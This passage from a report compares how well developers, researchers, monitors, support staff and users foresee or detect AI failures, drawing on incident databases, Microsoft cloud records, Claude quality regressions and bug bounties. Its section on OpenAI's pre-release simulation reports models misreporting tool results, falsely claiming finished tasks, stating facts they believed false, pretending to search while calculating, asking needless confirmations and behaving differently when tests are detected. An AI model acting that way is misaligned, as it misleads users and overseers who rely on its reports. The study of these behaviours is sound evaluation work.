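| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
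| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical limitations, which they can test for on their own computers. These two categories accounted for 51% of incidents, so the developers' main concerns were reasonable. Their largest omission was malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. In one case, scammers used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. The nearest warning from a developer might be that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces", which gives little idea of how someone might misuse them.

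Researchers gave much more attention than developers did to malicious use, though still less than its share of incidents, and far more to social and economic harm. Within privacy and security, leaks of personal information and attacks on AI systems each made up 6% of researchers' warnings, but leaks accounted for 7% of incidents and attacks for only 1%.

One way to compare the two groups is to measure how far each set of shares lies from the incidents:

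distance = ½ × Σ |g − a|

Here g is a category's share of the group's risks, a is its share of incidents, and Σ means summing over all seven categories. Halving the sum avoids counting each difference twice, since any excess in one category is matched by an equal shortfall across the others. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 100 points if the two lists have no category in common.

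Rao and colleagues didn't calculate this distance, but their figures give 30 points for developers. Discrimination's share of developers' risks was 17 points higher than its share of incidents, and system safety's was 13 points higher. For researchers, the excess was 14 points for socioeconomic and environmental harm, 5 for overreliance and 4 for privacy. Their total of 23 is a minimum because it counts no excess for discrimination or system safety. Researchers' distance would exceed developers' only if system safety made up more than 31% of researchers' risks, or discrimination more than 34%.

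By this measure the researchers came closer to what happened, but their lead depends on which incidents count. Paeth and colleagues point out that the database includes cases in which someone used an AI system to cause harm and nothing went wrong technically. A video generator that makes a convincing fake of a politician for a scammer is working as designed, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a failure. Rao and colleagues note a different problem, which is that news reports tend to omit social and economic damage because it takes longer to appear and is harder to trace. They regard the researchers' interest in such damage as forward-looking rather than mistaken.

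The distances change considerably when either category is left out and the remaining shares are scaled up to 100%.

| Categories compared | Developers' distance | Researchers' distance (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 30 | 23 |
| Without malicious use | 19 | 27 |
| Without socioeconomic and environmental harm | 29 | 13 |
| Without either | 17 | 16 |

Developers predict failures better than researchers if slow harms count as failures and misuse doesn't, but researchers do far better if only slow harms are excluded. The groups are nearly level when both categories are excluded, so the study doesn't establish that either group has better foresight.

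A distance of zero wouldn't establish it either, because the shares describe categories, not individual predictions. The warning about anime characters is in the same category as an incident in which the first female "CEO" in Google's image search was a Barbie doll, but the warning didn't predict that incident. Rao and colleagues did not match individual warnings with incidents, so their results can't provide scores for thoroughness or validity.

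Sorting errors could also affect the smaller differences. When GPT-4o sorted the researchers' risks as a test, it agreed with the human coders 83% of the time. It placed 32 risks, about 3% of the repository, under malicious use when the humans had placed them elsewhere. An error of that size could explain much of the 5-point gap between researchers and incidents for malicious use, but not the developers' 18-point gap.

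Copying also complicates the comparison, which used all 37,401 mentions and so counted a popular model's warnings again each time another developer reused its card. The comparison therefore measures how often a warning appeared, not how many developers had thought about it. However, Rao and colleagues report the same 44% and 37% for discrimination and system safety among the 2,863 different risks, which suggests that copying made little difference to the largest categories.

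Timing is a more serious problem for measuring foresight. The model cards date from July 2024 or earlier, but so do most of the incidents. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues had already counted more than 750. The study therefore mostly compares developers' concerns with failures that were already public. An older set of model cards, from October 2022, shows that developers' attention can shift, since the share of their risks that concerned malicious use had risen fourfold by July 2024, though only to 4%. Developers may have anticipated the growth of deepfakes and scams or read about it in the news.

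### Two ways of asking developers

In the 16 interviews, each about an hour long, Gao and colleagues asked developers what could go wrong at each stage of a project. They grouped the answers into eight concerns, then asked the 86 survey respondents to rate from 1 to 5 how important it was to address each one. Finally, two of the researchers labelled the 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database with the same eight concerns, using more than one label where necessary.

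Three of the concerns relate to data. Pre-training data is the large, general collection a model first learns from. Fine-tuning data is the smaller set developers use to adapt the model to a particular job. Data management covers how a team stores and transfers both the data and the model.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance | Incidents (of 874) |
|---|---|---|---|
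| Poor reliability or robustness | 8 | 4.27 | 440 |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 283 |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 270 |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 242 |
| Problems in fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 66 |
| Poor data management | 4 | 4.35 | 27 |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 18 |
| Problems in pre-training data | 5 | 4.52 | 4 |

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. Gao and colleagues did not publish rank correlations, but their table contains the data needed to calculate them. The rank correlation with the number of incidents is −0.72 for the survey ratings and +0.51 for the number of interviewees who raised a concern. Developers therefore appear to foresee incidents moderately well in the interviews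 but poorly in the survey, where the concerns they rated higher tended to have fewer incidents.

The difference probably comes largely from the questions. An interviewee who has to name problems unprompted is likely to mention the ones that come up at work, which tend to be common. A survey respondent sees the whole list and rates importance, which depends on both how much damage a failure would do and how often it happens. An engineer at the airline could rate a leak of passport numbers as more important than a wrong answer about baggage, and still expect a thousand wrong answers for every leak. If the airline then takes extra care to protect its passport data, leaks will be even rarer. Because the ratings aren't forecasts, a negative correlation with the number of incidents doesn't mean that the respondents predicted badly.

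The respondents also hardly distinguished between the concerns. The averages range only from 4.21 to 4.56, and even for harmful output, 78% of respondents chose one of the top two ratings. Ranking the averages from first to eighth hides how small these differences are, and the order could have changed if a few people had answered differently.

Many faults in data are also invisible to the outsiders who write news reports. The survey's three highest-rated concerns were fine-tuning data, leaks of private data and pre-training data, but together they account for fewer than 90 of about 1,350 incident labels. If a recruitment tool rejects women because its training data was unrepresentative, a newspaper can report the rejections but usually can't inspect the data, so the person labelling the incident will record biased output. A developer who had worried about the data would have been right about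 the cause, but the comparison would not count this as a correct prediction. Gao and colleagues themselves attribute the low number of data-related incidents to the fact that the database describes incidents from the user's side.

The first four concerns in the table are easier for outsiders to observe. Among those four, the rank correlation between importance and incidents is −0.2, which is practically no relationship for so few items. Most of the −0.72 correlation therefore comes from the difference between data problems and the other concerns.

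Eight concerns are also too few to support a firm conclusion. With eight items, a rank correlation must be above about 0.74 or below about -0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and neither figure is. The interview result is especially unstable, rising from 0.51 to 0.77 when leaks of private data are excluded and falling to 0.31 when harmful output is excluded. The test also assumes independent observations, but one incident could count towards several concerns.

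The eight concerns came from the interviews, so the table has no row for a kind of failure that none of the 16 developers mentioned. The comparison is therefore unsuitable for finding a blind spot that they all shared. A better design would derive the categories from the incidents before interviewing developers.

The developers' projects also involved different technology from the incidents in the database. Systems that analyse images featured in 43% of the incidents, but only 15% of the survey respondents had described such a project. Safety-critical systems, whose failure could kill someone or cause serious damage, accounted for 20% of incidents and 9% of the respondents' projects. Someone who builds a text summariser has little reason to worry about a self-driving car running a red light, so their failure to mention it is weak evidence of poor foresight.

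Despite these problems, both studies found that developers seldom raise misuse on their own. Five of the 16 interviewees mentioned malicious use, which appeared in 28% of incidents. Irresponsible or unintended use was rated least important but appeared in 31%. In one typical case, a company let software decide, without human review, which employees to dismiss. The interviews don't independently confirm the model-card result, because both teams downloaded almost the same set of incidents in January 2025. If the news media over-report misuse, both studies will have exaggerated the developers' omission.

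Developers seem to recognise the danger of malicious use when someone points it out. In the survey, 87% rated it as very or extremely important to address. A company that wants its engineers to anticipate misuse might therefore do better to show them past cases than to ask what worries them.

### Who makes incidents public

Records of who disclosed an incident are a different kind of evidence from a list of concerns. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* examined 202 incidents from 2023 and 2024 that AIAAIC had labelled as privacy or ethical issues. Two researchers read every report and recorded who first revealed the incident to the public. Some incidents had more than one source.

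| Source of disclosure | Incidents | Share of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and the general public | 76 | 38% |
| News media | 49 | 24% |
| Police, courts, regulators and other authorities | 46 | 23% |
| Researchers and fact-checkers | 22 | 11% |
| AI developers | 6 | 3% |
| Organisations that used the AI system | 4 | 2% |
| Organisations that held large datasets | 3 | 1% |
| Whistleblowers | 3 | 1% |
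| Ethical hackers | 2 | 1% |
| Not stated | 14 | 7% |

Victims and the general public were the largest single source of disclosures. The study also calls them the largest of its four broader groups, but by its own count external investigators (journalists, authorities and researchers) disclosed more, with 108 incidents, or 53%. The share for journalists is hard to interpret because AIAAIC mostly collects incidents that journalists have covered.

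Developers disclosed only six incidents, although the researchers held AI developers and their partners at least partly responsible for 67. Editors of the AI Incident Database began looking for official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had one. We can learn little from these figures about when developers detect failures, since a developer may have known about a failure for months before a victim complained to a newspaper.

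The 38% figure also does not show that frontline users are good at detecting failures, because many victims never used the system that harmed them. The category includes people who appeared in deepfakes, people who merely saw the fake content online, and people like the woman whom a shop's facial recognition system mistook for a banned shoplifter. Staff accused her of theft and told her to leave even after she had shown them three forms of photo identification. Such people learn about a failure because it happens to them, and they often did not know beforehand that the system existed.

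Only 20 of the 202 incidents, or 10%, were failures in the narrow sense of false, unexpected or disappointing behaviour by an AI system. Many of the others involved companies that used personal data without proper consent, or people who created fake images of someone else. The sample also excluded incidents without a privacy or ethics label. The results may therefore be a poor guide to who would first report a failure such as an airline's chatbot giving the wrong refund rule.

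The table has no separate categories for red teamers or auditors. Some auditors may be among the researchers or the authorities, and the two incidents that ethical hackers disclosed are the closest thing to red teaming. Both groups' numbers are low partly because the repository collects incidents, and a flaw that the company fixes before launch never becomes one. Support staff don't appear in the table because they normally pass complaints to a manager rather than to the press.

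### How much the databases miss

Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out how many failures of one kind never reach a database. They estimated how often users in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often different versions of its model gave an undesirable response. The researchers combined these figures with estimates of the number of people using chatbots.

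| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations in which a chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |

In 2025 the database had about one entry for every 330,000 estimated failures. Only six of the 12 entries described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three reported on safety tests, and three were general accounts that covered many people or chatbots.

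Someone who looked only at the database could also conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous in these conversations, when each conversation had probably become safer. Entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of bad responses rose about 1.7-fold. Since the number of relevant conversations tripled, the share that went wrong fell from about 60% to 33%.

These rough estimates assume that other companies' chatbots and users behave like OpenAI's, and the researchers allowed for their estimates of bad responses being off by a factor of two in either direction. An error of that size would barely change the comparison with 12 entries. The public learned of individual deaths through news stories and lawsuits, but only the developer could count warning signs across millions of conversations.

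If the databases missed every kind of failure equally often, each kind's share of the recorded incidents would still be correct. But small differences in the chance of being recorded can distort these shares badly. In the study of model cards, developers mentioned discrimination 11 times as often as malicious use, while the database had only 1.2 times as many incidents of discrimination as of malicious use. The developers' proportions would match those of actual incidents if a case of malicious use were nine times as likely to reach the database as a case of discrimination.

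Nobody has measured that ratio. A ratio of nine is not absurd, because a faked video of a politician is an obvious news story, whereas an applicant who loses a job because of a biased model may never find out. But plenty of scams must also go unreported, because some victims are embarrassed and others never realise that the voice on the phone was artificial. The true ratio could be well below nine, in which case developers did pay too little attention to misuse.

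Slow and widely spread harms are the least likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Each person loses a little, nobody can afford to sue, and no journalist takes an interest. The lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

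## Operating records, support tickets and user complaints

Companies that run AI systems keep records of many failures that never reach the news. Engineers log outages, support staff log complaints, and servers store conversations. These records are closer to daily use than the public databases, but they mostly show who detected a failure, not who foresaw it, because entries are usually made after something has gone wrong. Most of the published evidence comes from the companies themselves or from researchers who worked with them.

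### What automatic monitors miss

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for other businesses and records every disruption of its cloud services in one database. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of these records for generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 and compared them with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. Microsoft calls every entry an incident, including the many failures that harmed no one.

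A record begins when a person reports a problem or a monitoring program raises an alarm because a measurement, such as response time, has crossed a set limit.

| | People's share of reports | Monitors' share of reports | False alarms among people's reports | False alarms among monitors' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services | 38.3% | 61.7% | 6.6% | 11.0% |
| Other cloud services | 13.7% | 86.3% | 4.8% | 3.8% |

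People reported nearly three times as large a share of the problems in generative AI services as in other services. In generative AI services, they also raised fewer false alarms than the monitors did, whereas in other services the monitors were slightly more reliable.

One reason is that the company designed its monitors to catch outages. A monitor described in the study raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. A call fails if it returns an error or takes too long. When an airline's chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund rule, the call succeeds, because the server promptly returns fluent text. A monitor could catch the mistake only if it could check the answer against the airline's policy. A stricter limit on failed calls would produce more false alarms without catching this kind of mistake.

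But wrong answers can't explain the whole difference. Chen and colleagues examined the most severe incidents and found that 14.5% involved invalid output, because the model's answers were poor or a filter for harmful content malfunctioned. The rest were slow or unavailable services (49.8%) and failed deployments (35.7%), which monitors should be able to detect. If the mix was similar among less severe incidents, people must have reported many ordinary outages too.

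The monitoring was also immature. Of the generative AI services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. There were only 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 in other services. Microsoft may have improved its monitoring since February 2024, so the 38.3% figure could be out of date.

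The figures also combine reports from users, such as a customer complaining about gibberish, with reports from developers, such as a Microsoft engineer noticing an odd graph. The study shows that people catch failures that monitors miss, but without separate counts for the two groups, it doesn't show that users catch failures that developers miss. The low rate of false alarms probably also makes customers' reports look more accurate than they are, since support staff can clear up a misunderstanding before anyone records it as an incident.

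Reports from people were harder to act on. Engineers had to pass 14.3% of the generative AI incidents that people detected to another team, compared with about 9% of those that monitors detected. A monitor's alarm names the failed service and often links to a repair guide, while a person can usually describe only the symptom. A garbled answer, for example, could result from a faulty processor, a wrong setting, a programming error or a badly written request. Partly for this reason, generative AI incidents took 72% longer to bring under control than incidents in other services.

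### What support staff can predict

Support staff could in principle warn of a failure while it still affects only a few customers, but there is little evidence on whether they do. *What do Support Analysts Know about Their Customers?* (Montgomery and Damian, 2019) describes a field study at IBM, but the study covered conventional software and aimed to predict which customers would take their complaint to management, not which products would fail.

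Montgomery and Damian interviewed nine support analysts, at an IBM office in Victoria, Canada, and elsewhere, about why customers escalate complaints and what the warning signs are. One of the researchers also spent two months at the Victoria office and attended the support team's daily meetings. The signs included a long wait for a reply, a customer who raises a ticket's severity rating, and a customer who has escalated before. The researchers turned what they learned into 13 measurable features, used them to train a machine-learning model on more than 2.5 million support tickets, and tested the model on tickets held back from training.

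| | Model predicted escalation | Model predicted no escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Customer escalated | 8,153 | 2,046 |
| Customer did not escalate | 485,234 | 2,072,496 |

The model's thoroughness was 79.9%, but its validity was only 1.65%, so an analyst would have to read about 60 flagged tickets to find one that escalated. That can still be worthwhile, because only 0.4% of all tickets escalated and a flagged ticket was about four times as likely to escalate as an average one. Analysts could set aside 80.8% of their tickets while missing a fifth of the escalations. Montgomery and Damian chose this trade-off because IBM preferred extra reading to missed escalations.

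These scores are for a model built from the analysts' knowledge, and the analysts themselves might have done better or worse. During a four-week trial of the model in the Victoria team's meetings, staff could enter their own estimate of each ticket's risk, from 0 to 100, next to the model's. But Montgomery and Damian reported only that the meetings became more efficient, and didn't compare the staff's estimates with what happened.

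Escalation is also a poor proxy for product failure. When the researchers reviewed ten memorable escalations with the team, they found that the model had flagged five almost immediately because each of those customers had more than 200 closed tickets. When one of a customer's tickets escalated, IBM commonly escalated all the others too, including those about minor problems. An airline that used the same method might be able to predict which passengers would demand a manager without learning which of its chatbot's answers were wrong.

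Support staff may be more useful for sorting complaints than for predicting failures. At IBM, one level of support handled questions about how to use a product, where the customer was generally at fault, and the next level handled bugs. Staff who make that distinction every day could screen out users' mistakes, so that a considerably larger share of the remaining complaints would be about real faults.

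### Users who investigate

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 cases in which users noticed harmful behaviour by an algorithm during ordinary use and publicised or investigated it. They studied four in depth.

| Case | What users noticed | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | Image previews favoured white faces over Black ones | Thousands joined the discussion, and many posted test images | Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping |
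| Twitter, 2019 | A preview cut off two women's heads but not two men's | A few people discussed it | Little effect |
| Yelp, from 2011 | Good reviews seemed to disappear after a business declined to buy advertising | Business owners compared experiences and tested explanations | Lawsuits, which failed for lack of evidence |
| Booking.com | The lowest marks in every category still gave a hotel 2.5 out of 10 | Guests separately tried different marks and warned others in their reviews | The company later lowered the minimum score to 1 |

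Most of these users came across a failure while doing something else. The Twitter case of 2020 began when a researcher, Colin Madland, posted a picture of a video call with a Black colleague, and the preview showed only Madland. The users also knew what the result should have been without consulting a specification. Madland knew there were two people in the picture, and the hotel guests knew what score they had meant to give. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar refund rule doesn't know what the answer should be, so users probably detect wrong answers less readily than cases like these suggest.

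Users who could talk to each other could rule out explanations. On Twitter, one person posted a long image with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Others suggested that the algorithm might be selecting his red tie over Obama's blue one. After someone swapped the tie colours, the preview still showed McConnell. A support department that received the same pictures as separate complaints might not have run that test.

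The companies had sometimes looked for the same kind of failure that users later found. Twitter said it had tested its cropping for bias before using it. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system. After release, users pointed out that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. The developers had foreseen that the system could be biased but had not thought of religious bias.

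In all of these cases, users detected failures rather than predicting them. The cases also can't show how often users are right, because Shen and colleagues began with well-known examples and then searched the news and social media for more, a method that would probably miss false alarms nobody took up. In nine of the 15 cases, the person who started the investigation was a researcher or worked in technology, so "everyday users" doesn't mean typical customers.

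Public attention is a poor guide to whether a complaint is correct, so a company that acts only on the complaints that spread will miss some real failures. The Yelp complaints got a lot of publicity although nobody ever proved them, while the Booking.com guests were demonstrably right and got little. People with similar numbers of followers started the two Twitter cases, which concerned the same algorithm, but only one led to a change.

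Ordinary users' record looks less impressive when researchers count all their reports instead of just the famous ones. Ko and Chilana (2010), in *How Power Users Help and Hinder Open Bug Reporting*, studied the public bug database of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Most reports from ordinary users led to no change in the software, and a fairly small group of experienced, frequent reporters supplied most of the reports that did. A report that led to no change could still be correct, for example if it described a real bug that someone else had already reported.

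### When users noticed that Claude had got worse

Twice in eight months, users of Anthropic's Claude models noticed a decline in quality that the company's tests had missed. Anthropic published an explanation each time, so readers can compare what users and developers saw.

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse, and *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traced the decline to three overlapping bugs. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different purpose. In late August, a second bug began to insert occasional Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes prevented the model from choosing the most probable next word. Complaints that a model has become worse are common, however, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes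 about language models, observed that they often turn out to be unfounded.

On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed work among its servers made the misrouting much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the misrouting affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

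Anthropic's tests did not reveal the problem. According to a passage of the postmortem that Willison quotes, one reason was that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A low failure rate also barely changes an average score. If 0.8% of the questions in a 500-question benchmark went to the wrong server, and the model got half of those wrong as a result, it would lose two questions, which could easily be chance.

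Some users had a much worse experience than average, because once a message had gone to the wrong server, the next messages in the conversation usually went there too. One person could receive a series of poor answers while another saw nothing unusual. The exposure formula assumes that failures occur independently, so it would overestimate how many users were affected and underestimate how noticeable the failures were to them.

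The complaints clearly showed that something was wrong, but not what was causing it. Each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic's staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find examples to study. Engineers fixed the routing bug on 4 September, 30 days after it appeared. In its public log of the problem, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

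McAllister announced that Anthropic would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems customers use. But in March and April 2026, users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline in quality to three changes the company had made to the product.

| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days | What internal checks had found |
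|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Slightly worse results but much faster answers |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | No problem |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | No problem in several weeks of tests |

Anthropic's developers correctly predicted that less reasoning would make the results slightly worse, but they misjudged how much users would mind and later concluded that they had made the wrong trade-off. Developers can thus predict a system's behaviour accurately and still misjudge how much it matters, which the users in this case knew better.

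The second change contained a bug. The product was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it kept deleting it at every later step, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments had made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and many employees were not using exactly the version that customers had. So staff who use their own product don't necessarily see what customers see. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests on the instruction to write shorter answers, and one showed a 3% drop in performance.

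Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not. This suggests that automated reviewers may soon catch more of these failures before release. Opus 4.7 was released three weeks after the bug, so its review could not have spared customers at the time.

Anthropic was slow to accept that the users were right. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic says it began to investigate in early March but found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Both accounts can be true, since a company that constantly receives unfounded complaints has some reason to doubt new ones.

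The users who helped most were probably not typical. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes people exchanging test results and prompts to work out what had changed. A senior director at the chip maker AMD wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Anthropic gave credit for identifying the problems to people who had used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. As at Mozilla, the quality of the reports seems to have mattered more than their number.

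Neither episode can be scored for validity, because nobody has counted how many complaints users made in months when nothing was wrong. In both episodes, performance also fell from a level users already knew. A model that had always been poor at some task would not have produced the same sudden rise in complaints.

### Forecasting failures from past conversations

Developers can learn from users before complaints arrive by taking conversations that people had with an old model and seeing how a new one would have replied. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, building on work that some of them had published in December 2025. Their study is one of the few attempts to compare developers' numerical forecasts with what happened after release.

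The researchers took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind was the forecast. After the release, the same grader examined real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, including 700,000 with GPT-5.4 from March 2026.

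Here are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, alongside the rates for its predecessor, GPT-5.2. All figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished a task when it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treated as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
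| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In one impressive forecast, the simulation correctly predicted that the model would misreport its tools' results about three times as often as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error across its forecasts of a factor of 1.5. If the true figure was 10, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7.

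The researchers made their worst error on the last behaviour in the table, which they call calculator hacking. It was 21 times as common as they had predicted. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

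A forecast also has to beat simpler methods. The easiest is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues used a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities, as the Brier score does, and tends to give more weight to errors about common behaviours. Without the forecast for false statements of fact, the simulation would have had the better average.

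However, the simple method can never predict a change, which is what a developer most needs to know about before a release. Among the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the simple method for eight. Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI already used to assess new models. Across three releases, both methods could make predictions for 13 changes of that size. The difficult prompts got the direction right in seven cases, hardly better than chance, while the simulation got it right in 12.

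Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely recognise them as tests. When asked to tell tests from ordinary use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones. Developers are therefore less likely to be misled by a model that behaves better when it detects a test.

The forecasts in the table are not strictly foresight, because the researchers registered them on 20 April 2026, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. They had registered an earlier set on 6 March, before the model came out, but then improved the simulation. They had not looked at the results when they registered the new set, so they couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit. The original forecasts did not beat the simple method either.

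OpenAI also already knew about the 20 behaviours. The researchers had an automated system search the simulated replies for new ones. They report that this search would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which the behaviour first appeared. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, the behaviour was fairly common, and they ran the search after the release.

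OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also finds only what the grader can recognise, so a grader without information about the airline's policy would miss a wrong rule about wheelchair batteries. The study excluded business accounts and companies that connect their own products to OpenAI's models, so it would not have included an airline's chatbot.

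In this method, users supply the situations, including many that no developer would have thought to test, without having to describe what they know. Developers supply the unreleased model and the means to run it on hundreds of thousands of conversations. Neither group could make these forecasts alone, so the accuracy of the forecasts is weak evidence of how well developers predict failures from their own knowledge.

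Independent examiners could make rough forecasts from public conversations, without access to a company's records, but they would still need a way to run the new model before its release. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and 64% of the time the forecasts correctly identified which of two models would behave better.

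## Bug bounties and public red-teaming contests

Companies can also pay outsiders for the flaws they find. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay, and a red-teaming contest is a short event with prizes. The participants don't clearly belong to any one group in the pipeline. Like red teamers, they search for flaws deliberately, but they choose where to look and usually test a product already in use, without seeing the company's internal data.

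Bounties are much older in computer security than in AI. Netscape started one in 1995. A company that runs a bounty publishes a list of the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. An outsider who finds a flaw sends a report explaining how to reproduce it. Employees check that the flaw is real, covered by the rules and not already reported. The first person to report a valid flaw gets the money, and later reporters usually get nothing. The company then tries to repair the flaw before an attacker discovers it.

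A bounty hunter who reports a security hole that nobody has exploited yet is foreseeing an attack. Bounties also leave unusually good records, because employees often log and date the flaws they find in the same system. If researchers can learn which flaws attackers used, they can compare what employees, outsiders and attackers each found in one product. The flaws attackers used are close to an independent list of real failures, because attackers choose them without consulting the other two groups.

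### Employees, outsiders and attackers

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for two web browsers in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*. They collected valid reports of security flaws in Firefox from 2012 to 2022 and in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, from 2008 to 2022. They used a US government catalogue and comments on the reports to identify flaws that attackers had exploited. Ordinary people use a browser's stable releases, while testers and bounty hunters are the main users of its development releases.

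| | Chromium | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from employees | 13,137 | 4,229 |
| Reports from outsiders | 12,221 | 1,837 |
| All valid reports | 25,358 | 6,066 |
| Flaws known to have been exploited | 37 | 18 |
| Employees' reports that concerned stable releases | 50.1% | 45.9% |
| Outsiders' reports that concerned stable releases | 78.9% | 57.8% |
| Exploited flaws that affected stable releases | 100% | 88.9% |

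Employees and outsiders reported significantly different types of flaw in both browsers. In Chromium, employees most often reported code that reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported code that keeps using memory after releasing it. In Firefox, both groups reported the same type of error most often, but in different parts of the browser. Differences remained when Atefi and colleagues looked only at stable releases, so they weren't just due to the groups testing different versions. The mathematics of combining testers would predict such differences between people with different methods, and they suggest that a bounty finds flaws a larger internal team might miss.

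Outsiders' reports resembled the flaws attackers exploited more closely than employees' reports did, at least in which release they concerned. Outsiders' reports still differed significantly from the exploited flaws in both release and severity. In Chromium, 71.4% of exploited flaws were rated "high" severity, compared with 45.3% of outsiders' reports. In Firefox, 62.5% of exploited flaws were rated "critical", compared with 25.8% of outsiders' reports. XPConnect, the Firefox component that attackers exploited most often, rarely appeared in outsiders' reports.

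These differences may reflect what attackers want more than what they can find. An attacker gains little from a flaw in a version that only testers run, and may find many minor flaws and ignore them. Atefi and colleagues recommend paying bounty hunters to concentrate on the types of flaw that attackers use, but warn that 37 and 18 cases may be too few to generalise from. Like the studies of incident databases, their study compared types of flaw, not individual predictions.

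### Rediscovery as a measure of difficulty

An outsider's report is worth little if an employee would have found the same flaw a week later, or if no attacker would ever have found it. Atefi and colleagues estimated how hard flaws are to find by counting rediscoveries, in which a second person independently reports a flaw someone has already reported. If several people find a flaw, an attacker probably can too.

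| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who reported flaws | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
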